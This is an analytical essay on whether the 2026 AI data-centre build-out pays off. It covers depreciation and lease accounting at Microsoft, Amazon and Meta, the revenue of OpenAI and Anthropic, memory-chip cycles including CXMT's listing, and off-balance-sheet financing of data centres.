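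Five companies are too few to settle the question, but the share price moves are weak evidence of which company was earning the best return. Investors seem to have reacted mainly to growth and spending that differed from their expectations, and their reactions also depended on the state of the market that day.

### How depreciation works

When a company buys a building or a chip, it pays upfront but spreads the cost in its accounts over the number of years it expects to use the asset, called its useful life. The yearly charge against profit is called depreciation. Spreading the cost is reasonable because a building that lasts 20 years helps to earn revenue in all 20, but it makes profit depend on an estimate of the asset's useful life.

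In July, Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centers and office buildings from 15 to 25 years. If a building cost $10 billion, spreading that cost evenly over 25 years instead of 15 would reduce the annual depreciation expense from about $667 million to $400 million.

| Invented $10bn building | 15-year life | 25-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid to build it | $10bn | $10bn |
| Yearly charge, years 1–15 | $667m | $400m |
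| Yearly charge, years 16–25 | none | $400m |
| Total charge | $10bn | $10bn |

With the longer life, the company reports $267 million more operating profit in each of the first 15 years and $400 million less in each of the next ten. The increase and the decrease each total $4 billion, so operating profit over the full 25 years is the same. The building's cost and the amount customers pay to use it do not change either.

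The effect is larger for a building that is already partly depreciated. After five years on the old schedule, the company would have charged $3.33 billion and have $6.67 billion left to depreciate. It would spread that over the remaining 20 years of the new life, so the yearly charge would fall from $667 million to $333 million.

### Which assets Microsoft's change covers

Microsoft's new estimate of 25 years applies to its buildings, not to the servers and chips inside them. Hood said on the call that it covered "datacenters and office buildings". The annual report lists servers and network equipment separately, with useful lives of two to six years.

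The distinction matters because about two thirds of Microsoft's $41 billion of capital spending in the quarter was for short-lived assets, mainly processors. If Microsoft depreciates that $27 billion over six years, the yearly charge would be about $4.6 billion. If the other $14 billion is all buildings, their yearly depreciation would be about $0.9 billion under the old estimate and $0.5 billion under the new one. The change would therefore reduce yearly depreciation by less than a tenth of the charge for the short-lived assets. Microsoft expected only a minimal benefit to its operating income in the year to June 2027.

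An earlier change raised profit much more per dollar spent. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* quotes filings showing that in July 2022 Microsoft increased the useful life it assumed for its servers and network equipment from four years to six. For $10 billion of servers, that lowers yearly depreciation from $2.5 billion to $1.67 billion. The $833 million reduction is about three times the reduction for a $10 billion building.

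Burry's estimate that cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion is about this equipment, so Microsoft's change to the useful life of its buildings is not evidence for or against it.

Chips can wear out, but they more often become outdated while they still work. Microsoft said its latest AI chip, Maia 200, delivered 30% more performance per dollar than its newest existing hardware. An older chip can still make money when computing is scarce, which supports Nvidia's point that customers were heavily using its chips from 2020. If there is too much capacity, owners will probably switch off their least efficient chips first. A chip's useful life therefore depends on future demand, and six years could be about right if there is a shortage but much too long if there is a glut.

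### Why Microsoft's spending forecast fell

The longer building life has a bigger effect on reported capital spending, through leases. Microsoft rents many of its data centers. It counts finance leases, which resemble buying a building with borrowed money, as capital spending, but leaves out operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rent.

One test is how much of the building's expected life the lease covers. Companies commonly treat a lease that covers 75% or more as a finance lease. A 15-year lease covers all of a building's life if the company expects the building to last 15 years, but only 60% if it expects 25, so the company's estimate can change how the same lease is classified.

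This is why Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast from about $190 billion to about $175 billion without planning to build less. Benzinga's *Microsoft’s $15 Billion Capex Cut Isn’t a Cut at All* (2026) explained this the day after the results. Anyone comparing Microsoft's new figures with its old ones, or with another company's, now has to add back the missing leases.

The change makes some numbers look better, but it should leave Microsoft's free cash flow slightly lower than it would otherwise have been, because more leases count as operating leases. Microsoft calculates free cash flow by subtracting the cash it pays for property and equipment from its operating cash flow. Rent on operating leases reduces operating cash flow, while repayments on finance leases do not appear in either figure. Meta's measure is stricter because it already subtracts those repayments.

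### The arguments for and against longer lives

The main defense of longer useful lives is Ooi's point that a data center's land, building, power and cooling outlast its chips. A building that lasts 25 years could hold four successive sets of chips that last six years each. Charging the whole building to the first two or three sets would overstate costs in the early years and understate them later. Amazon went further and said its computing campuses could earn money for more than 30 years.

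This is convincing for the shell of the building. Offices and warehouses often last much longer than 25 years, and a connection to the power grid may become more valuable if new ones are hard to get. Microsoft also said that the new estimate reflected its experience operating these buildings.

The argument is less convincing for power and cooling equipment. New AI chips tend to use more electricity and produce more heat in the same space, so an old building may need expensive changes before it can hold them. Microsoft's experience also comes mostly from data centers built before the AI boom. And a building that could last 25 years earns nothing if no one needs the computing inside it.

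Critics such as Burry say that long useful lives for assets make profits look better than they are. Microsoft's change to the useful life of its buildings has only a small effect on profit, and Hood explained to investors both the change and its effect on the spending forecast. The criticism would be much stronger if a company extended the useful life of its chips just as newer chips were making them obsolete.

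### The costs that profits do not yet include

Even when a company estimates its equipment's useful life accurately, its profits look better than its cash flow during a fast build-out. It subtracts only a fraction of this year's spending from this year's profit, along with fractions of the much smaller amounts it spent in earlier years. BTW Media made a related point about Microsoft's leases, which can drop out of reported capital spending even though the leased assets are still part of the build-out. The table shows how far depreciation charges lagged behind cash spending.

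| Company and period | Cash spent on property and equipment | Depreciation and similar charges | Operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, year to June | $115.9bn | $38.5bn | $155.2bn |
| Amazon, second quarter | $54.2bn | $20.0bn | $27.5bn |
| Meta, second quarter | $30.1bn | $6.4bn | $18.8bn |

If a company kept spending the same amount every year, its depreciation would rise to about the level of its spending, after about six years for chips and much longer for buildings. Meta's quarterly depreciation would then be about $24 billion higher than in mid-2026, an increase larger than its quarterly operating income. Amazon's would be about $34 billion higher, also more than its operating income. Microsoft's operating income would fall by half.

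Those results assume no growth in revenue, which is much too pessimistic. The companies are building because they expect more customers, and Meta's quarterly revenue was $13 billion higher than a year earlier. But by the same calculation, if Meta keeps spending at its current rate, it must eventually earn another $24 billion a quarter before depreciation to keep its operating income from falling.

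### A rough estimate of Amazon's return

Amazon publishes enough information for a rough estimate of its return. AWS's operating income was $6.4 billion higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, or about $26 billion at an annual rate. In the year to June 2025, Amazon spent $107.7 billion on property and equipment. If that spending produced all the extra profit, it earned about 24% a year before tax. The return is about 15% if measured against the $173.0 billion Amazon spent in the following year.

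The first figure is probably fairer, because a data center takes time to build and fill, but neither is precise. Amazon's spending includes warehouses, which makes the return on its data centers look lower than it was. Some of AWS's growth came from older equipment and ordinary cloud services, which makes the return on AI look higher than it was. Amazon does not say how much profit its AI business makes.

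The estimate also depends on how long the chips last. Suppose $60 billion of the earlier year's spending went on servers that Amazon depreciates over six years, at $10 billion a year. If they last only three years, the annual charge should be $20 billion. The extra profit then falls from about $26 billion to $16 billion, and the return falls from 24% to a little under 15%, which could still be acceptable. Depreciating $40 billion of buildings over 25 years instead of 15 would add only about $1 billion a year to profit.

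The evidence from Amazon suggests that its cloud spending was paying off, at least so far, and Google Cloud's higher profits suggest the same for Google. Microsoft's rising costs are a reason for caution, and Meta's accounts do not show whether its AI spending has paid off. Some of the cloud companies' revenue came from AI developers that were spending investors' money. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in its latest financial year, about 7% of its total.

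### Which measures to trust

The headline figures differ in how easily a change on paper can move them.

| Measure | Rise in the value of investments | Longer useful life | Shift to operating leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net income | raises it | raises it | little effect |
| Cloud operating income | no effect | raises it | lowers it slightly |
| Operating cash flow | no effect | no effect | lowers it |
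| Reported capital spending | no effect | no direct effect | lowers it |

Net income is the worst guide to the return on data centers, as Alphabet's quarter shows. Cloud operating income is much better, provided that the company has not recently changed the period over which it depreciates its equipment. Adding depreciation back to operating income removes that problem but leaves out the cost of the chips, so the resulting figure is meaningful only alongside capital spending, including new leases.

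BTW Media suggested tracking Alphabet's cloud revenue, cloud operating income, operating cash flow and capital spending. If operating cash flow catches up with capital spending while cloud profit margins hold, the data centers are helping to pay for themselves. The comparison also works for Amazon and Microsoft, but less well for Meta, which has no cloud division.

Free cash flow has the advantage that investment gains and estimates of how long equipment will last do not affect it. But it counts the whole cost of a data center before the first customer arrives, so an excellent investment and a terrible one look the same during construction. Negative free cash flow at Amazon and Alphabet in the summer of 2026 showed that they were building faster than their operations could pay for. The spending earns a return only if each year's chips bring in more cash than they cost, including their share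 of the building and the electricity, before the company replaces them. The chips bought in 2026 will not reach the end of their six-year life until 2032.

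## Whether demand for computing and memory would last

The chips that cloud companies bought in 2026 will earn a return only if customers keep paying for computing into the early 2030s. In mid-2026 customers wanted more computing than the industry could supply. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose by nearly half from the second quarter to the third, but OpenAI's sales then stopped growing for two months.

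Memory makers, whose shares led the July fall, also faced the risk that their profits could collapse even while demand was growing, because memory prices depend on small differences between supply and demand.

### Uber's AI budget

During the June slump, CBS News' *Big Tech is all in on AI* described investors' fear that companies were putting trillions of dollars into AI without enough customers to pay for it. Yet in the best-known case of that spring, the ride-hailing company Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. These tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, write and edit software on an engineer's instructions. Uber had encouraged its staff to use AI with an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by their usage, according to Fortune (2026).

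An optimist would see this as a sign of strong demand. If Uber spent the money evenly, it was buying AI at three times the planned rate.

But a leaderboard rewards use whether or not the use is worth anything. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, said of the connection between rising use of Claude Code and more useful features for passengers, "That link is not there yet." Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported that by early June Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool.

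That limit is high, because it allows each employee $18,000 a year per tool, or $36,000 for two tools. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, of whom 100 spend $5,000 a month and the rest spend $500. A $1,500 monthly cap cuts the company's bill from $950,000 a month to $600,000. If the 900 lighter users later double their spending, the bill rises to $1.05 million, more than before the cap, and it can keep growing until most of the staff reach the limit.

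Other companies had similar trouble. The consulting firm KPMG surveyed 204 US executives in May, and only 26% said they could fully see what it cost to run AI. KPMG's Rahsaan Shears told Axios that clients were spending their budgets faster than they had expected. A company surprised by its bill can raise its budget or tighten controls, and many would not have to choose until they planned for 2027. Uber probably reached this point early because it employs so many software engineers, so its experience is a limited guide to what a retailer or a hospital will spend.

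### What OpenAI and Anthropic earned

Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic was telling prospective investors its second-quarter revenue had grown at least 14-fold in a year. Anthropic published detailed accounts on October 26, when it filed to sell shares to the public, and added its third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI publishes no such accounts, and its figures come from unnamed people who know what it told investors.

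| Revenue in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | about $4.7bn | – |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | a little under $7bn |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | $10bn |

Anthropic's first-quarter figure is its half-year revenue minus its second-quarter revenue. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported the half-year revenue. OpenAI's second-quarter figure is calculated from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which reported growth of nearly 50% in the third quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter results are unaudited, but they are more reliable than OpenAI's because a company can face lawsuits over false statements in a share filing.

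Compared with a year earlier, third-quarter revenue was about 12 times as high at Anthropic and almost three times as high at OpenAI. But Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Percentage growth tends to slow as a company gets bigger, but the revenue Anthropic added also fell, from about $6.9 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. Without price cuts and discounts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million, the same usage would have produced an increase of about $6 billion, still less than in the second quarter.

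*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reported that by the end of September about 11,900 businesses were each bringing Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier. However, its five largest customers provided roughly $8 billion, about a quarter of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules, and it will lose some of that money if it enforces them more strictly.

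Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run. Adding Anthropic's sales to the cloud companies' AI sales may therefore count some spending twice.

The DSHR's Blog had argued in July that AI companies inflated demand by selling their services below cost. That was a fair description of Anthropic in late 2025, when it took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, but in the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08 per dollar. It returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but this was only about 3% of revenue and included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

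The argument is stronger for OpenAI. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, more than its revenue. Investors were therefore paying for a large part of the computing OpenAI used. The loss does not show that OpenAI loses money on each answer ChatGPT gives, since much of it presumably came from developing new models.

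These revenues were growing rapidly but were still small compared with spending on the build-out. In the second quarter the two developers together took in about $18 billion, while Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent $171 billion on capital investment. The developers' revenue did not need to match that spending, because the hyperscalers have many other customers and their equipment should last for years. But most of the demand needed to justify the spending had yet to appear.

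### OpenAI's flat autumn

In early November, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed the growth to new models, steep price cuts and AI agents, which carry out work for customers with little supervision. But a month later, reports based on the Wall Street Journal's sources said that OpenAI had ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% less than it had planned.

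Annualized revenue is a company's sales over a short period scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's version involves some guesswork because it combines income from current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products.

The reports of $10 billion in quarterly revenue and a flat annual pace of $50 billion are consistent. Revenue of $10 billion a quarter is $40 billion a year, so sales must have risen quickly during the summer to reach a $50 billion pace by the end of September. If the pace then stayed flat through December, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. The next quarterly figure could therefore look healthy even though growth had stopped in September.

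People inside OpenAI said that customers had not increased their spending, and blamed the company's newest model. Forlini (2026) reported the same connection in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company's advertising business was growing rapidly and that the economic potential of AI was still at a very early stage.

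If OpenAI's sales stalled because of GPT-6.2, demand for data centers may not fall much, since a customer who moves to Anthropic still needs computing. If customers had instead reached the limit of what they wanted to spend on AI, Anthropic's sales should have slowed sharply too. Anthropic's fourth-quarter results, the first since its stock market debut in November, will therefore be more informative about total demand than OpenAI's stalled sales.

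### Long leases and short customer commitments

About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from charges based on how much AI customers used, and many of those customers had made no long-term commitment to keep using it. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's own obligations last much longer. One equipment lease will cost about $125 billion over five years.

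Anthropic had committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic may be able to avoid part of this spending, because about $214 billion is in deals that it can end or that depend on conditions not yet met.

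These contracts make chip orders steadier than the AI sales that are supposed to pay for them. If AI customers cut back in 2027, much of the equipment will arrive anyway. This gives chipmakers some protection in the short run, but the eventual surplus could be larger than if Anthropic could cancel. About $69.8 billion of the commitments falls due in the year to September 2027. That is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace, so it was counting on more growth.

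### How lower prices can raise or lower spending

In June, Axios reported that the price of renting computing power was falling, while the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic remained expensive. By autumn, both companies had cut some of those prices. Lower prices can make total spending rise or fall, but some investors took cheaper computing as bad news for AI shares.

Suppose a software company pays $10 each time an AI system checks a change to its code. The company checks only the 1,000 riskiest changes each month and spends $10,000. When the price falls to $5, it checks all 4,000, and its monthly bill doubles to $20,000.

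An insurer that pays $10 for AI to read each of 1,000 claims would spend $10,000. If the price fell to $5, it would still have only 1,000 claims to read, so it would spend $5,000. When the price halves, total spending by all customers rises only if they use more than twice as much AI.

Demand for chips also depends on why the price fell. If the AI company halved its price by accepting a lower profit, processing the insurer's claims takes as many chips as before, but if a better program halved the computing needed, it takes half as many. A customer who switches to a smaller model needs fewer chips too. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that some companies needed "a reliable workhorse — not a supercar".

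The third-quarter results fit the software company's argument better. Both developers cut prices and still increased their revenue by nearly half. They also released better models in the same period, so the price cuts may have contributed little to that growth. OpenAI's stalled sales show that low prices did not guarantee growth.

Not all computing was getting cheaper. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on computing bought under short-term deals, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. It had also sometimes wanted more capacity than cloud providers would supply. A developer that needs thousands of the newest chips at once can face a shortage even while rents on older chips fall. Anthropic's costs are good evidence that demand still exceeded supply in the autumn, at least for the computing that leading developers wanted.

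Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought in June that cheaper computing could hurt memory makers such as Micron but would help the hyperscalers, because they buy so much of it. That is true of equipment they have yet to buy, but they also rent out equipment they already own. If rents fall, a server bought at 2026 prices will take longer to pay for itself.

### Why memory is a boom-and-bust business

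Computers use two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data that a processor is working on, and flash keeps data when the power is off. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside AI processors, is made of DRAM chips stacked so that data can move faster.

A new memory factory costs billions of dollars and usually takes years to build and bring to full production, so makers cannot add much supply when demand jumps. Buyers cannot easily use less either, because phones and servers do not work without memory, and memory is often a modest part of their total cost. Prices therefore have to rise a lot before demand falls to match supply.

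Memory prices fall in a surplus. Most of a factory's cost is already spent, so its owner keeps it running as long as the price covers materials, power and labor. Standard memory chips from different makers are also close substitutes, so sellers compete mainly on price.

The table shows an invented market in which each chip costs $6 to make and a 10% price rise reduces purchases by only 1%.

| Invented memory market | Chips buyers want at $10 | Chips made | Price | Makers' profit |
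|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 100m | 100m | $10 | $400m |
| Shortage | 105m | 100m | about $14.80 | about $880m |
| Three new factories open | 110m | 115m | about $5.50 | loss of about $60m |

Chipmakers can lose money even while demand grows if they add too much supply. In a hypothetical case, a shortage of 5 million chips more than doubles the makers' profit. Three companies each build a factory large enough to fill the shortage, adding 15 million chips in total. Demand keeps growing in the meantime, but by less than supply, and the makers lose money. The slump in flash memory in late 2022 was a real example.

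Buyers can make the swings worse. If they fear a shortage, they order more chips than they need and store the extra. Once they stop worrying, they use up the stored chips and order less for a while, even if their own sales have not changed. A memory maker with full order books therefore cannot be sure how much of the demand will last.

AI also added to the shortage of ordinary memory. High-bandwidth memory takes up more factory capacity per gigabyte than standard DRAM, so when makers produce more of it for data centers, they have less capacity to make memory for phones and personal computers. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix could then charge high prices for both kinds of memory.

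### CXMT's debut in Shanghai

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM, began trading on July 27 on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. The listing was the largest in that market's history, according to Liu (2026) in *CXMT surges 472% on debut to become most valuable mainland China-listed firm*.

CXMT's shares closed their first day 466% above the offer price, according to Ma and Tao's *CXMT debuts with record A-share IPO* (2026) and BNN Bloomberg's *China memory chipmaker CXMT's shares soar in a blockbuster share listing* (2026). That valued the company at 3.28 trillion yuan, or more than $450 billion. At one point that day, it was briefly worth more than Intel. Other reports gave different figures for the rise because the price moved during the day. Liu's 472% comes from the morning, Subhani put the rise at nearly 500%, and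 CNA's *What is CXMT* (2026) reported more than 500%.

Subhani blamed the threat of future competition from CXMT for the sell-off in SK Hynix and Micron shares that followed.

The first-day jump gave CXMT no extra money to build factories, because a company that lists its shares receives only the offer price. CXMT raised about $8.5 billion. The closing value and the 466% gain imply that the offer valued the whole company at a little over $80 billion, so it sold only about a tenth of its shares. When so few shares are available, eager buyers can push the share price far above what they would pay per share for the whole company.

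The $8.5 billion figure was also already public. Hsiao (2026) had discussed it on July 16 in *CXMT's US$8.5 billion IPO signals China's accelerating challenge to global memory leaders*. The new information for rivals' shareholders on July 27 was how cheaply CXMT might be able to raise money in the future. At the closing price, it could raise another $9 billion by selling only 2% more of the company.

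CXMT explains only part of the fall in memory shares. Micron's shares had already slumped in June, and in July Sandisk's fell further than Micron's, even though Sandisk makes flash memory and CXMT competes in DRAM. Funds that had bought memory shares with borrowed money were also selling in the last week of July.

### Overreaction or early warning

Subhani called the selling "a bit of an overreaction". CXMT did not yet make high-bandwidth memory on a commercial scale, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominated that market. An AI data center could not simply replace its SK Hynix memory with CXMT's. Subhani also expected the worldwide memory shortage to last until at least 2030, which would leave room for another supplier.

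The argument is convincing for 2026 and probably for 2027. A company that raises money in July cannot have a new factory running by the end of the year, and high-bandwidth memory is harder to make than standard DRAM. Buyers also test it at length before putting it beside processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars.

CXMT can hurt Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron without selling any high-bandwidth memory. All three also sell standard DRAM, and part of their profit in 2026 came from its high price. If CXMT supplies more of the memory in phones and laptops, that price will fall. The three companies would then have a reason to shift more production to high-bandwidth memory, which could eventually lower its price too.

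Hsiao expected the listing to speed up China's move into advanced DRAM and high-bandwidth memory and to increase competition worldwide. US export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chipmaking equipment, were pushing the Chinese industry onto a different technical path. The controls could delay CXMT, but they also give Chinese customers a strong reason to buy from a domestic supplier, even if its products are somewhat worse.

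A share price reflects many years of profits, so investors could reasonably react to a competitor that would not matter until 2028. On Fundstrat's figures, Micron traded at about 5.4 times its expected 2027 earnings. If Micron matched those earnings every year through 2030, its profits from 2027 to 2030 would equal about three quarters of its share price. If memory prices collapsed after 2027, shareholders would have earned back less than a fifth of the price by then. The shares were therefore very cheap if the shortage lasted until 2030 and possibly expensive if it ended two years earlier.

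This makes it hard to judge from CXMT's products alone whether investors overreacted. SK Hynix's drop of more than 13% in a day does seem too large for news about a company whose share sale was already public knowledge. It seems less extreme if the debut led investors to rethink how long record memory profits could last, especially as Samsung and SK Hynix were planning a large expansion of their own.

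### The forecast of a shortage until 2030

The most direct measure of a memory shortage is the contract price, which large buyers negotiate with makers for a quarter or longer. Spot prices, for immediate delivery, change daily and can move on rumor. If contract prices fell for several quarters, that would be a strong sign that the shortage was ending. Rising prices would be much weaker evidence for Subhani's date, because increases in every month up to December 2026 would be consistent with a shortage ending in either 2028 or 2031.

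Suppliers' statements also need some discounting, because suppliers can get higher prices and longer contracts from buyers who expect a long shortage. Buyers' actions are stronger evidence. Micron's customers signed long contracts and paid some of the money in advance, which they probably would not have done if they had expected memory to be plentiful and cheap in 2028.

Those contracts protect Micron less if they fix the quantity but let the price follow the market. Even with a fixed price, a large customer paying twice the market rate will press for new terms, and a supplier that wants that customer's next order may agree.

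The autumn evidence on demand was mixed. Anthropic was paying extra for computing it needed quickly and had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing contracts up to 2030. Much of the equipment for those contracts will need memory. OpenAI, the other large developer, had flat sales and was missing its own targets. If that continued, it would probably have to slow its purchases of computing, regardless of its summer plans.

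The forecast that the memory shortage will last until 2030 is weaker on supply than on demand. High prices in 2026 gave every memory maker a reason to build, and factories started that year could be running well before 2030. For the shortage to last that long, demand would have to keep growing faster than new factories could add supply, or makers would have to hold back while their rivals expanded, which they found difficult in earlier booms. The evidence supports a shortage in 2026 and makes one in 2027 likely, but the forecast for 2030 is closer to a guess.

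## Whether the build-out could be financed

The largest cloud companies could still borrow huge sums in 2026, but borrowing became more expensive as the year went on. Their cash from operations no longer covered everything they wanted to build. Smaller data center companies, and the funds and insurers that lent to them, had much less protection if demand fell short of expectations.

### From profits to borrowing

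For years, the hyperscalers built their data centers mainly with profits from software, advertising and cloud services. By the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together had only about $7 billion of free cash flow. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin, had argued in January that AI companies would have to turn from operating cash flow to debt. It forecast a rapidly growing role for private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market).

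Five large technology companies sold $159 billion of bonds in the first five months of 2026, more than the roughly $150 billion they sold from 2020 through 2024, according to Duprey's *In 5 Months, Big Tech Has Borrowed More* (2026). That comparison leaves out 2025, when borrowing had already jumped. Goldman Sachs (2026) put the hyperscalers' bond sales that year at $108 billion, enough to pay for 27% of their capital spending. It expected debt to cover about 33% in 2026 and 35% in 2027, leaving the rest to come mainly from the companies' own cash.

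Amanda Lynam, the bank's head of credit strategy research, thought the hyperscalers were borrowing early by choice. They had little debt for their size, and a new investment took between three months and two years to bring in money. Her account fits Microsoft better than Amazon and Alphabet, whose spending in the second quarter exceeded the cash from their operations.

### Where the August figures came from

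On August 11, Subhani reported that companies had raised roughly $450 billion to $490 billion in visible AI-related bonds and loans, and that off-balance-sheet debt and future leases had reached about $1.65 trillion. The article gave no source for these figures and did not identify the companies or period they covered.

The upper end of the first range almost certainly comes from Goldman Sachs. The Taiwanese financial site cnyes, in *人工智慧領域高達五千億美元的借貸狂潮正在與Uncle Sam爭奪債券買家* (2026), puts the bank's estimate at $489 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in 2026 up to about late July. The figure for all of 2025 was $322 billion. Goldman counted borrowers across the whole AI industry, and hyperscalers accounted for $194 billion, or 40%, of the total. The $450 billion figure has no obvious source and may be an older count.

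Other counts from that summer were much lower, mostly because they covered fewer borrowers. TrendForce's *AI Capital Expenditure Floods the Bond Market* (2026) counted about $244 billion of bonds from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX by July 9. Morgan Stanley estimated AI-related debt worldwide at nearly $236 billion by the end of May, as Zawya (2026) reported. The industry is unlikely to have borrowed another $250 billion in two months, so Goldman probably counted more kinds of debt than Morgan Stanley did.

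The $1.65 trillion comes from a study by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported in *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* (Yamada, 2026). The study covers Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, and some of its data are estimates. The total had grown eightfold in four years and was larger than the $1.35 trillion of debt on the companies' balance sheets. Meta had about $420 billion of these obligations, nearly three times its recorded debt, and Oracle had $273.3 billion. Nikkei published the study on July 21, before Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta reported their second-quarter results, so most of its figures are from the end of March.

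Adding the two August figures would be a mistake, because the first is what many companies borrowed in about seven months and the second is what five companies had promised to pay over many years. Some of the $1.65 trillion is also unlike a loan, since it covers contracts to buy chips and servers that suppliers had yet to deliver, and a company that pays for those gets equipment in return.

### How a data center lease stays off the balance sheet

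A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a particular date. Under US accounting rules, a company adds a lease to its balance sheet only when it can start using the property. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) compares this to a family that has agreed to rent a vacation house for the next five summers. The family has to pay the rent, but a list of its debts would include only the mortgage and the car loan.

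BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes the usual arrangement, in which a new company, often a joint venture, builds and owns the data center. Investors put in part of the money and the company borrows the rest. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake and signs a long lease or promises to buy the computing capacity, and it may also guarantee some of the new company's obligations. Lenders are willing to lend because the hyperscaler is very rich and has promised to pay.

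The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80% of the joint venture behind Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data center in Louisiana, which kept the debt off Meta's balance sheet, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The bonds yielded 6.58% despite a strong credit rating of A+.

In a hypothetical example of the accounting, a joint venture finances a $10 billion data center with $2 billion from investors and $8 billion borrowed at 6.5%. It will repay the loan in equal yearly installments over 20 years. A cloud company agrees to pay rent of $900 million a year for 20 years from the day the building opens, and to cover the running costs.

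| Invented $10bn data center | Just before it opens | Just after it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Joint venture's debt | $8bn | $8bn |
| Rent the cloud company has promised | $18bn | $18bn |
| Liability on the cloud company's balance sheet | none | about $11.2bn |

The liability is smaller than the promised rent because money due in 20 years is worth less than money due now. The table uses a 5% interest rate to convert future rent into today's money. For leases that have not begun, companies usually disclose the plain sum of future payments, so the published totals tend to exaggerate how much borrowing these leases replace.

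The practice is legal, and the companies disclose the commitments in notes to their accounts. The cloud company avoids paying $10 billion upfront, and its recorded debt is lower for a few years. But if the building opens on schedule, the liability will appear on its balance sheet whether or not it has found customers for the computing capacity.

### How much the companies had promised

Estimates of these commitments rose throughout 2026. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the rating agency Moody's had found $662 billion of leases that had not yet begun at the end of 2025. Later estimates covered more companies and more kinds of commitments.

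| Who counted | Companies | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, February | Five hyperscalers | Leases not yet begun | $662bn |
| Nikkei, July | Five hyperscalers | Leases and purchases | $1.65tn |
| Morgan Stanley, August | Five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom | Leases ($1.1tn) and purchases ($1.7tn) | $2.8tn |
| Federal Reserve, November | Seven technology companies | Leases, purchases and guarantees | over $3tn |
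| European Central Bank, November | The five hyperscalers, Nvidia, Broadcom and Anthropic | All off-balance-sheet commitments | over $4tn |

Much of the increase from $662 billion to $4 trillion therefore reflects wider coverage. The fairest comparison, between the Moody's figure and Morgan Stanley's figure for leases alone, suggests that leases rose by about two thirds in little more than half a year. Microsoft accounted for a good part of that rise. Its off-balance-sheet leases grew from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one financial year, according to the credit news service 9fin.

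The largest total, the European Central Bank's $4 trillion, probably also counts some data centers twice. If Anthropic promises to rent computing from a cloud company, and the cloud company leases a building to provide it, both promises count toward the total. But the total may also leave out some obligations. In October, the rating agency S&P Global said the biggest technology companies were likely to have more AI-linked liabilities than were known at the time (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*).

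### Wider credit spreads in July and August

A credit spread is the interest a borrower pays above the government bond rate, measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Over the year to the summer of 2026, the average spread for a group of leading AI borrowers that Goldman Sachs follows rose from a low of 74 basis points to nearly twice that. The increase adds about $70 million a year in interest on $10 billion of new bonds. Amazon could easily afford that, and spreads for companies in real trouble are many times higher, but investors were demanding more compensation to lend even to some of the world's most profitable companies.

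Demand for hyperscalers' bonds weakened sharply in July. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calculated that investors placed nearly $5 of orders for every dollar of these bonds in February, but less than $2 in July. Fortune (2026) reported that the same ratio for all investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, fell by only about half a point. Investors had therefore become reluctant to buy the hyperscalers' bonds in particular. Bank of America reached the same conclusion after a poorly received Amazon bond sale that month, telling clients that "Investors are pushing back".

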